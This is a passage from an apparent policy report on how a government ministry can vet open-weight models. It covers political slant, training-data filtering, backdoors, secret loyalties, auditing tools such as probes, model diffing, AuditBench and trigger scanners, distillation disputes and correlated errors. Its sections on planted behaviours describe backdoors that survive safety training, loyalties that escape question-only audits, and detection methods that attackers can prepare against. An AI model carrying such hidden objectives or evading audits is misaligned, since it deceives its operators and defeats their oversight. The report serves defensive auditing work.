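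Operators routinely compress models because compressed models need fewer chips. Thomson Reuters does so and reports that its compressed models do tasks almost as well as the originals. Chen and colleagues do not report separate neutrality scores for compressed and uncompressed copies of Thomson, so it is unclear whether its new political answers hold up better under compression than those of R1 1776. The ministry should therefore repeat its tests after compressing a model.

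Thomson's values may be more durable than those of R1 1776, because the team trained them in at several stages and the last stage used thousands of provocative questions. But much of the later training was about law and tax, which could have weakened the earlier changes, although the neutrality scores suggest that it did not.

### Knowledge that the developer left out

Snowdon needed so little further training because Qwen probably already knew most of what its old answers left out. DeepSeek's R1 also seems to have known facts it left out, since its reasoning sometimes mentioned a banned subject that its final answer avoided. Chen and colleagues assumed that developers add most political slant in post-training, after the model has learned its facts, and their results are consistent with this. An operator faces a harder task if the developer removed the facts from the training data before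 pre-training.

O'Brien and colleagues studied such removal as a way to build open-weight models that could not easily help anyone make biological weapons. Before training, they removed documents about dangerous biology from the text. A program searched hundreds of millions of documents for suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the pre-training text. In another version, a small text classifier then decided which of the flagged documents in the last part of the training data were harmless enough to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

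The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, with and without the filter, each on 550 billion tokens. It tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biology text. Protections added after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much training. The filter did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

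A developer could use the same method for censorship. If a government had its companies remove every document about a protest, a border dispute or a successful tariff from the training text, an operator would download a model that had never learned about it. A few thousand corrected replies might then teach the model to admit that the protest took place, but would not teach it what happened. When asked, the model would give a vague or invented answer, as models often do on obscure subjects, rather than refuse or look evasive.

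Nobody has shown that any developer does this with political subjects, and the biology result may not carry over in full. A political event turns up in many more places than a laboratory technique, so a filter would probably miss some mentions or remove a lot of useful text. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also much smaller than Qwen3.5-397B. A well-funded operator could use far more than 300 million tokens. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion in its extra pre-training, more than 600 times as many, and its model learned new law from them.

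Documents work better than fine-tuning for supplying missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the knowledge filtered out of their training data when it was included in a prompt. That was a problem for biological security, but it would help a ministry, which could give a model the file on a past trade dispute that its training didn't cover. The ministry has to know that the file is relevant, though, because a model with a gap in its knowledge won't suggest looking for it.

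Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some properties fixed in pre-training may resist later changes, but argue that an open-weight developer has little reason to make useful abilities hard to restore. Their argument is persuasive for mathematics or coding, where gaps would make the model less popular. It is much less persuasive for the history of a territorial dispute, because a government might want the gap and few customers would notice it.

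### Training data that the operator never sees

An operator could find gaps and slants more easily by reading the training data, but most open-weight developers, including Qwen's, keep it private. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that among 2026 papers that used only one model family, an open-weight one, 61% chose a Chinese model, and 83% of those chose Qwen. Qwen, which Thomson Reuters had to correct, is therefore about the most common starting point in this kind of research.

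Chen and colleagues list control of the data as a principle of sovereign AI and acknowledge that they have no control over what went into the original model. For this reason, *Project Greenhouse*, an effort to build a search system from fully open parts, doesn't count Thomson as fully open or sovereign. It also notes that the researchers had to put considerable effort into changing Qwen's values before they could start on the law.

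Without the data, an operator can correct only what its tests reveal. The Thomson team knew to look for political slant in a Chinese model, and it could write questions about Taiwan or Turkey because these topics are well known to be contested. It would have had less reason to test whether the model favours one accounting standard or plays down the costs of a particular payment system. If a developer had trained in a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, the experts' examples and the provocative questions might not have triggered it, and it might have survived all the later stages.

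Chen and colleagues argue that if an operator builds each new model from its own previous one, it will hardly matter after several generations where the first model came from. They may be right about skills, which the operator keeps measuring and improving. The argument is weaker for values, because nothing in later training counteracts a slant that no test has found, so the operator would pass it on to each new generation.

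Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether repeated rounds of training will add up to a better model or cause a drift that eventually sends them back to a fresh open-weight checkpoint. An operator who went back would have to take on another developer's unseen data, repeat the work on values, and look for a new set of side effects.

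## Hidden objectives and how an operator can look for them

Tests like the Thomson team's can miss a tendency that rarely appears or that the model denies. An operator that holds the weights can search for such tendencies in ways that a hosted model's customer cannot. In published tests, these searches succeed often enough to be worth doing but also miss a lot.

### Open slants, backdoors and secret loyalties

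An open slant appears whenever its subject comes up, as Qwen's did on Taiwan. A backdoor is a bad behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls that actor the principal. Under its definition, nobody has told the model's operators, auditors or users about the loyalty.

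A backdoor can serve a loyalty, so the two overlap. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, describes two scales. One measures how many situations trigger the loyalty, and the other measures how far the model chooses its own actions. A model with a narrow loyalty might produce one fixed output after one phrase. A model with a broad loyalty would slant any memo that touched its principal's interests, choosing how to do so each time. A finance ministry in a trade dispute has more to fear from the broad kind, because nobody has to trigger it.

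The developer's leaders could plant such a behaviour, and so could an employee acting alone or for a foreign state. Forethought warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves. An outsider could also place text online in the hope that developers will collect it for training, or alter a published model and upload the altered copy. Checking the file's hash against the developer's protects an operator from the altered copy, but not from a behaviour planted before the developer published the model. A virus scan doesn't help either, Microsoft explains, because it looks for malicious code and a planted behaviour exists only in the weights.

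In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had planted survived standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. According to the ICML paper, audits that only questioned a model have missed planted loyalties.

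### Reading and comparing activations

An operator can question its own copy of the model as often as it likes. The operator can also write the first words of the model's reply and let the model finish, or drop the chat format and have the model continue a plain text, two methods that many hosted services don't allow.

The operator can also read the model's activations. The simplest tool for this is a probe, which turns the activations at one point in the model into a score:

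s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the operator chooses the numbers w₁ to wₙ and b so that the score separates examples the operator has already sorted. Both halves of the examples might contain the same true sentences, which follow an instruction to be accurate in one half and an instruction to mislead in the other. A high score on a new reply means that its activations resemble those in the misleading half.

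*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes have reached an AUROC above 99% on test models with planted backdoors, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. But a probe can only detect bad behaviour as it happens, so testing before the model goes into service would reveal a backdoor only if someone happened to set off the trigger. A probe is more useful as an alarm that runs while officials use the model, and a customer of a hosted model cannot install one.

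Comparing two models can reveal tendencies that nobody thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) collected 100 million matched pairs of activations from two models reading the same text. They then trained a program to break the activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a subject or an attitude. The program reserved some features for one model only. Without being told to look for politics, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

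They checked these features by steering, adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it. Steering the Qwen feature switched censorship on and off. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret.

In an artificial test where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answers, their method found more of the real differences between models than older versions did, but usually raised more false alarms. They think this is a worthwhile tradeoff in a safety audit, and it probably is for a ministry with staff to follow up the alarms. Comparison shows only differences, so it won't reveal a bias that both models share, such as favouring the same government. An operator learns the most by comparing a finished model with the same developer's checkpoint from before post-training, where one is public, because any difference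 must have been introduced between the two.

### Concealed facts in censored Chinese models

Most research on hidden behaviour uses models that the researchers altered themselves, and hidden behaviour may be easier to detect in these than in real ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that their developers trained to avoid certain subjects. Qwen's models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give true ones, so they must have learned the facts.

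The team had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust the methods and 90 for the test. An uncensored American model answered each test question 20 times. After another model checked the recurring facts, the team had an answer key of more than 1,500 facts. They then asked two Qwen models each question ten times and counted how many of these facts appeared in the answers.

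The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts over its ten answers when asked in the ordinary way, and 73% after further training on general examples of honesty. None of those examples touched the sensitive topics, so the training could not have supplied the missing facts.

Two methods that don't change the weights also worked well. In one, the researchers put 16 questions with truthful answers on other subjects in the model's context before asking about the sensitive subject. In the other, they had the model continue a plain text in which a censored Chinese AI answers and an unbiased AI then gives a better answer. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, which Thomson Reuters started from. These models had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and their scores rose a good deal.

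Some of the methods that worked had little to do with honesty, such as filling the context with unrelated conversation or further training the model on ordinary instructions and replies. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods mainly disrupt the habit of withholding information, which would fit the finding that R1 1776 lost its new habits when it was merely compressed. But training on the same ordinary instructions with replies written by DeepSeek made the model less honest.

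Having the model write the user's next message had worked in earlier studies, but here it lowered both models' honesty scores. A tool for listing the features in a model's activations revealed little that was not already clear from the text. No method eliminated all the false answers.

Models were much better at spotting a false answer than at avoiding one. When the researchers showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, it judged the reply's accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored American model did. Asking the model directly whether its reply contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller Qwen model answered yes more often after true replies than after false ones.

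A ministry could copy most of this cheaply, but it would not have the researchers' answer key or their list of the 12 topics to ask about. If it asks an honesty-trained copy of the model about the costs of a foreign payment system, ten answers may contain more true statements than before but still include some false ones, with nothing to mark which are which. The ministry can put the same question to the original and the retrained copy and have a person check the points where they disagree. None of these methods will reveal facts that the developer kept out of the training data.

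### Auditors against models with planted behaviours

Censorship is fairly easy to notice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not normally disclose. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, which a ministry drafting a tax on AI companies would want to detect.

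An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and many replies whose first words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
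| Chat, and many user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many plain texts continued by the audited model | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work by prompting, using a helper model to write prompts in bulk. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the rest, they made little difference or lowered it. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which the auditing agent then investigated.

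This suggests that an operator gets much of the practical value of holding the weights from being free to prompt the model in unusual ways. The activation tools did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs on an easier version. It succeeded in eight runs with a tool that listed features related to AI governance, but in 15 with each of two bulk prompting tools.

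The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the versions most resistant to admitting anything, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which version best resembles a leading model with a real hidden objective. They also warn that all the versions may be too easy a test, because narrow further training leaves clearer traces than a tendency that developed throughout training.

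The agent was partly responsible for the failure. It never used a simple text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one, and in other runs it saw good evidence but misread it. A stronger model or a patient human team might do better. In an earlier exercise with one altered model, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. However, the scoring was generous to the agent, since a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Every model in the set also had something hidden, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

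### Scanning for triggers

Backdoors need a different search, because an operator could ask a thousand sensible questions without including the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and no guess about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, especially those used to plant a backdoor.

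The scanner first has the model write freely, 510 times with different settings, and collects the strings that keep turning up. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs that it is a trigger:

- While the model processes the question, its activations draw very little on the suspect string, as if it handled the string separately.
- The model's choice of words becomes much less random.
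- The reply is one that the model would hardly ever have given without the string.

Strings that score well go through a final test of whether they really change the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading open-weight models. Microsoft advises using the scanner alongside other defences.

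Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the method may miss triggers that vary with the context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports this warning with a model whose trigger was a theme (an obsession with a fictional series), not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 free samples from the model related to the theme. The paper's scoring method ranked that sample second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. This tested only the sampling step, in one model. But a trigger that matters to a ministry is more likely to be a theme, such as a trade dispute, than an odd string of characters.

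*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find backdoor triggers by a calculation on the weights, without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models roughly a thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-397B. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it. Anyone able to plant a backdoor in a major release can also read this research, so success rates against unprepared attackers are best treated as upper limits.

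### How likely a planted loyalty is

The ICML paper calls secret loyalties a neglected threat that researchers should prioritize. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with a loyalty the developer admits to, but a hidden one is designed to escape both. Its example from a deployed model matches Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts, which are weak evidence of a hidden plan. Nobody appears to have caught a developer deliberately planting a loyalty in a released model.

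Banerjee's own emphasis has shifted. In October 2025 Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, called the risk underrated. By May 2026 he still expected it to become serious, probably within a few years, but argued that it is easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model develops without anyone intending them. He gives five reasons:

- Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could repeat the attack on a test model and learn what traces it leaves. He calls this a weak claim, because it is possible but not necessarily likely.
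- The attacker would probably have to give instructions to an AI research tool in plain language, so a developer can watch its staff's messages.
- Models from different developers are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another's work.
- A culprit whom investigators identify can be shut out for good, though this works less well against states.
- There are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 of high priority, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 lesser ones if every insider with access to training counts.

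Monitoring staff and shutting out culprits are up to the developer, so they don't help a ministry that suspects the developer itself. Most operators can't repeat the attack, though a national testing centre might be able to. The ministry can, however, have models from several developers review the same memo, provided that the models do not descend from one another. It can also list the principals that matter to it, which takes less time than listing everything that could be wrong with a model.

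Banerjee himself doubts that cross-checking will last, because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull so far ahead that there will be no comparable model to check its models against. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, since an operator can choose among several of similar strength. His timetable also concerns catastrophes, such as a small group seizing power, and he expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research on their own. Current models can already slant a memo on digital taxes, which takes much less ability.

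The ministry can take more comfort from the developer's incentives. Published weights remain available for study, so a developer that planted a secret loyalty in them would risk researchers finding it within the next ten years with tools that do not exist yet. An open slant would serve the developer or its government nearly as well, and the developer could attribute it to the training data. So the ministry should expect open slants far more often than secret loyalties, and spend most of its testing time on slants.

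### A checking procedure

An operator with a few engineers and access to the chips that will run the model could work through the following steps.

1. Download the model from the developer's own page, and check its hash and any accompanying code.
2. List the principals with a stake in the advice. For the finance ministry these are the developer, its largest investors, its home government and the other side in the trade dispute.
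3. Run matched case files for each principal, built from real past papers with the names and dates changed, because a hidden tendency may not show in something that looks like a test.
4. On the subjects that matter most, have the model continue plain texts and answer after a run of truthful examples. Train a spare copy on general honesty examples, and compare its answers with the original's.
5. Run a trigger scanner, and compare the model's features with those of its earlier checkpoint if there is one.
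6. Once the model is in service, keep a probe running, store the exchanges securely, and have an unrelated model review the memos behind large decisions.

The operator needs to repeat steps 3 to 5 after any further training or compression. It should also test its auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 56 models, so a ministry can give its team several of them, mixed with clean ones, without revealing which are which. This measures the team's own detection and false-alarm rates, which are more useful than anyone else's published score.

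The detection rate determines how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model contains a planted behaviour. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20 in every 1,000 models of this kind contain one, and that the team never raises a false alarm. If the team catches 88% of these, about the scanner's rate on fixed triggers, it clears about 982 models, of which two or three are bad. A cleared model then has about a 0.25% chance of being bad, down from 2%. If the team catches 22%, as the agent did on the hardest models in AuditBench, it clears about 996 models, of which about 16 are bad, and the chance falls only to 1.6%.

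The true rate may be lower still against an attacker who has prepared for the tests, and no one can measure it. A clean result also doesn't cover situations unlike those tested. If the ministry's case files all concern tariffs and the next dispute is over access to a payment system, the model will be advising on a subject where nobody has checked it.

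## Shared ancestry among open-weight models

A ministry gains little from asking several models to review the same memo if the models are copies of one another. Many open-weight models are nearly copies, because anyone may build on published weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Thomson Reuters' model was also built from a Qwen checkpoint.

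Two developers' models can be related because one started from the other's checkpoint, one was trained on the other's outputs (distillation), or both were trained on much of the same text. Outsiders can often prove that two models share weights, but they can seldom prove distillation and can only guess how much the training text overlaps.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, the programming tool that OpenAI later threatened to cut off, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer named Fynn noticed within hours that Cursor's service returned an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the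 discovery. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have mentioned the base model from the start. Moonshot did not object, and confirmed that Cursor had a commercial licence through a hosting company.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pre-training the base model, mostly on code, and then updated all the weights through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, estimated that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. Singapore's team contributed a little over 1% of the computing behind its Llama model.

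Even so, Moonshot's quarter of the computing could account for nearly all of what Cursor's model would tell an official about tariffs. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its speed and its results on tests of coding knowledge, and had little reason to change what Moonshot had taught it about politics or trade. A vendor could likewise train Kimi K2.5 heavily on tax law and sell it as a tax adviser under a new name. If the finance ministry used that product to check a memo from Kimi K2.5, both the memo and the check would rely on Moonshot's training for everything except tax law.

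Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. By November, Cursor had told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. Few operators have a parent company with enough chips to make such a phase-out possible.

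### The accusations about distillation

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, explained in Senate testimony that developers now often use it to create synthetic training data, with one model writing examples that another learns from. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

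In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

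In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September it put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million between May and July. The two figures cannot be added because the periods overlap. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic named seven developers in all, including Z.ai, and alleged that Alibaba had used the material to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of Qwen. Two days before that report, the FBI and two other US security agencies had named six Chinese companies that they accused of mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

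On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report. Its Finding 3 is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones. The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, which use Chinese models but would not know how Moonshot or Alibaba trained them. The chairmen cite federal investigations on distillation, and the committees also consulted leading American developers and received classified briefings. The report therefore does not independently confirm the developers' allegations, at least not in a form the public can check.

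The accused companies have said less in response than their defenders have. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, according to a story carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later named SenseTime too.

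Other objections are better. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build the model, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own innovations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American developers, cautions that the exchange counts are unverified allegations and that Chinese models' rising test scores don't show whether the gains came from distillation or good engineering.

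Anthropic has a fairly strong case that the collecting took place. The company says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, although only Anthropic has the logs. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has shown how much of the material went into any one checkpoint. Release dates settle the question in a few cases, since a Qwen checkpoint published before May 2026 cannot have been trained on anything Alibaba collected between May and July.

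### What distillation passes on

According to Anthropic, the three developers it named in February mostly wanted skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. A model that learned these skills from Claude may share Claude's ways of approaching a problem, and some of its mistakes, without sharing its views on digital taxes.

In DeepSeek's alleged campaign, Anthropic also observed requests for Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help train Chinese censorship into its own. The company doing the distilling picks the questions and decides which answers to keep, so an operator cannot infer a distilled model's values from those of the model it learned from.

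Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's, nearly 300,000 times in ten days according to Infobae. A ministry that compared Claude with the hosted version of Kimi during those days could have been comparing Claude with itself. A copy of Kimi run on the ministry's own machines can't redirect requests this way.

A model can also inherit from another indirectly. CNAS pointed out in June that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can freely distil it from that developer's model. Two Chinese models may therefore share an American ancestor even if one of the developers never queried Claude. American open-weight models may also come to descend from closed American models. The House committees recommended giving a national open-weight project "lawful access" to leading American models for training, which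 would make the project's models less useful as a check on the closed ones.

### Subliminal learning

A model can sometimes pick up another model's tendencies by training on text unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the 2025 experiments in which Alex Cloud and colleagues found this. They told a model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

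Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Google model. It appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same base model. A likely reason is that the teacher's choice of numbers carries slight traces of its weights. When a student with nearly the same weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights also move towards the teacher's in other respects. If the student's weights are unrelated, learning the same numbers does not change how much it likes cats.

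The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, not to training in general. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for an operator that updates every weight, as Cursor did. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the explanation harder to check for the GPT models.

Meaningless data, such as lists of numbers, passes on tendencies only between models that share a base. Ordinary replies can carry a tendency from one family to another, and DeepSeek's replies made Casademunt and colleagues' Qwen model less honest. But this doesn't always happen. The small models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama and distilled from R1 hardly censored anything. Between families, the content of the data seems to matter most, and an operator can read that content before using it.

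A model is harder to protect when it learns from a related model. Suppose the ministry further trains a Qwen checkpoint on sample memos written by a different Qwen derivative, which is easy to do with so many available. Officials could read every memo and remove the slanted ones, and the training could still pass on traits of the second model that none of them can see in the text. The ministry should test the model that writes the memos as carefully as the one it trains, or use a writer from another family and accept that its own model will pick up some of a second developer's habits.

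### Shared text and shared mistakes

Developers that never use each other's models still train on many of the same public web pages. American models have picked up recognisable phrases from Chinese state media this way. The web also holds a growing amount of text written by other models. Some overlap may come from data-labelling companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House report expresses concern about American data-labelling companies that supply Chinese developers. If one of these companies also works for American developers, the same people may be writing examples for both.

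Developers keep their training data private, so nobody can measure the overlap directly. Researchers can instead measure one likely result of it, shared mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult questions, and all 37 got 160 of them wrong. Each of the 160 had nine wrong answers, and if the models had picked among these at random, the most popular would have drawn about 23% of the models. Instead, all 37 gave the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. When every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be mistaken, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

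Newer models tested on Colombian law did much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the answer most of them gave was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A ministry that consulted all 15 models while drafting a tax law could therefore get the right answer from some of them while the majority recommended another.

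*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes coincide more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. An operator that picks the four strongest models it can find will therefore tend to pick models whose mistakes coincide.

Models can make the same mistakes without shared ancestry, because some wrong answers are nearly right and capable models tend to choose them whatever their training. The cause of shared mistakes makes no difference to a user who compares models to catch errors, but it matters to one who is checking whether a developer has steered a model's advice. Two models that both misread a statute may still have developers with opposite interests in a trade dispute.

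### How many advisers four models are worth

A short calculation turns correlated errors into a number of advisers. Suppose n models each estimate how much a digital tax would raise, and the ministry takes the average. Each model's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance of the average error is

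σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the n models are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For four models and a correlation of 0.6, m is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. The ministry has paid to run four models, but together they are worth less than half an adviser more than one model alone.

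| Models consulted | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.6 | Worth at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the models' errors have correlation r, adding more models cannot give the ministry the equivalent of more than 1/r independent advisers. Adding one model whose errors are less correlated with the others' helps more than adding six with the usual correlation.

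The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the advice is a number. It therefore doesn't apply to a choice between retaliation and negotiation, which can't be averaged. It also leaves out any error that all the models make every time. If each model always overestimates revenue by 10%, the average will too, however low the correlation between the rest of their errors.

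The 87% from the Colombian test covers only questions that models had already got wrong, so it is not r. The ministry can estimate r by giving the models its old tax proposals without the results, subtracting the revenue each tax actually raised from the models' estimates, and correlating the errors. For a usable figure, it needs several dozen cases whose results were not in the models' training data.

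When correlations are unequal, adding an adviser can make the group worse. Suppose the errors of three models correlate at 0.3 with one another, which makes the three equivalent to 3 / 1.6, or about 1.9, independent advisers. The ministry then adds a fourth model without knowing that it is a renamed derivative of one of the three, which in effect gives one developer two votes. If the errors of those two models correlate at 0.95, the four are equivalent to 16 / 8.9, or about 1.8, independent advisers, by the same calculation with each pair's own correlation.

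### Tracing a model's ancestry

The chairmen of the House committees warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An operator that has the weights of both models can check for this by comparing them. A model that started as a copy usually has weights close to those of its base, while separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same data. Heavy further training weakens the match. A matching design alone is weak evidence of shared ancestry, because developers copy each other's designs.

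A customer that can only send questions to a model has weaker evidence of its ancestry. Composer 2's origin came out through an internal name that Cursor could easily have changed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* grouped 37 models by the mistakes they shared, and a customer could do the same with a suspect model and several of known origin. Accurate models share mistakes even without common ancestry, so the comparison would suggest a shared origin only if the suspect resembled one family much more than it resembled other models of similar strength.

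A model's answer when asked what it is gives only weak evidence of its ancestry. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites a DeepSeek model calling itself ChatGPT as evidence of distillation. The same reasoning would imply that Anthropic distilled Qwen, because Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes said it was Qwen when users asked in Chinese. In the blog post *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, Gjorgjievski (2026) thinks a more likely cause was some mixture of stray text in the training data, sensitivity to the question's wording, and perhaps intermediaries that sent the question to a different model.

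The House report would require more of sellers. Its 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Software companies already use bills of materials, which list a program's components so that buyers can tell whether a faulty component affects them. A useful list for a model would name the base checkpoint and its hash, any models whose outputs went into training, and the main datasets.

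Such a list would have settled the question of Composer 2's base model on the first day, because Cursor knew the base and had a licence for it. It would reveal much less about distillation, since a company that collected Claude's replies through fraudulent accounts would not list Claude. A developer may also not know how much of its web text another model wrote. The recommendation is not law, but a ministry can already require the list in its contracts and reserve the right to cancel if the vendor omits a base model.

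## Choosing when to update

What a ministry learns from testing a checkpoint and tracing its ancestry applies only to that checkpoint, and a better one will eventually come out. A ministry that hosts its own model can choose when to switch, whereas the provider of a hosted model makes that choice for its customers, sometimes without telling them. The ministry still has no say in what the new checkpoint contains.

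### What a frozen checkpoint gives

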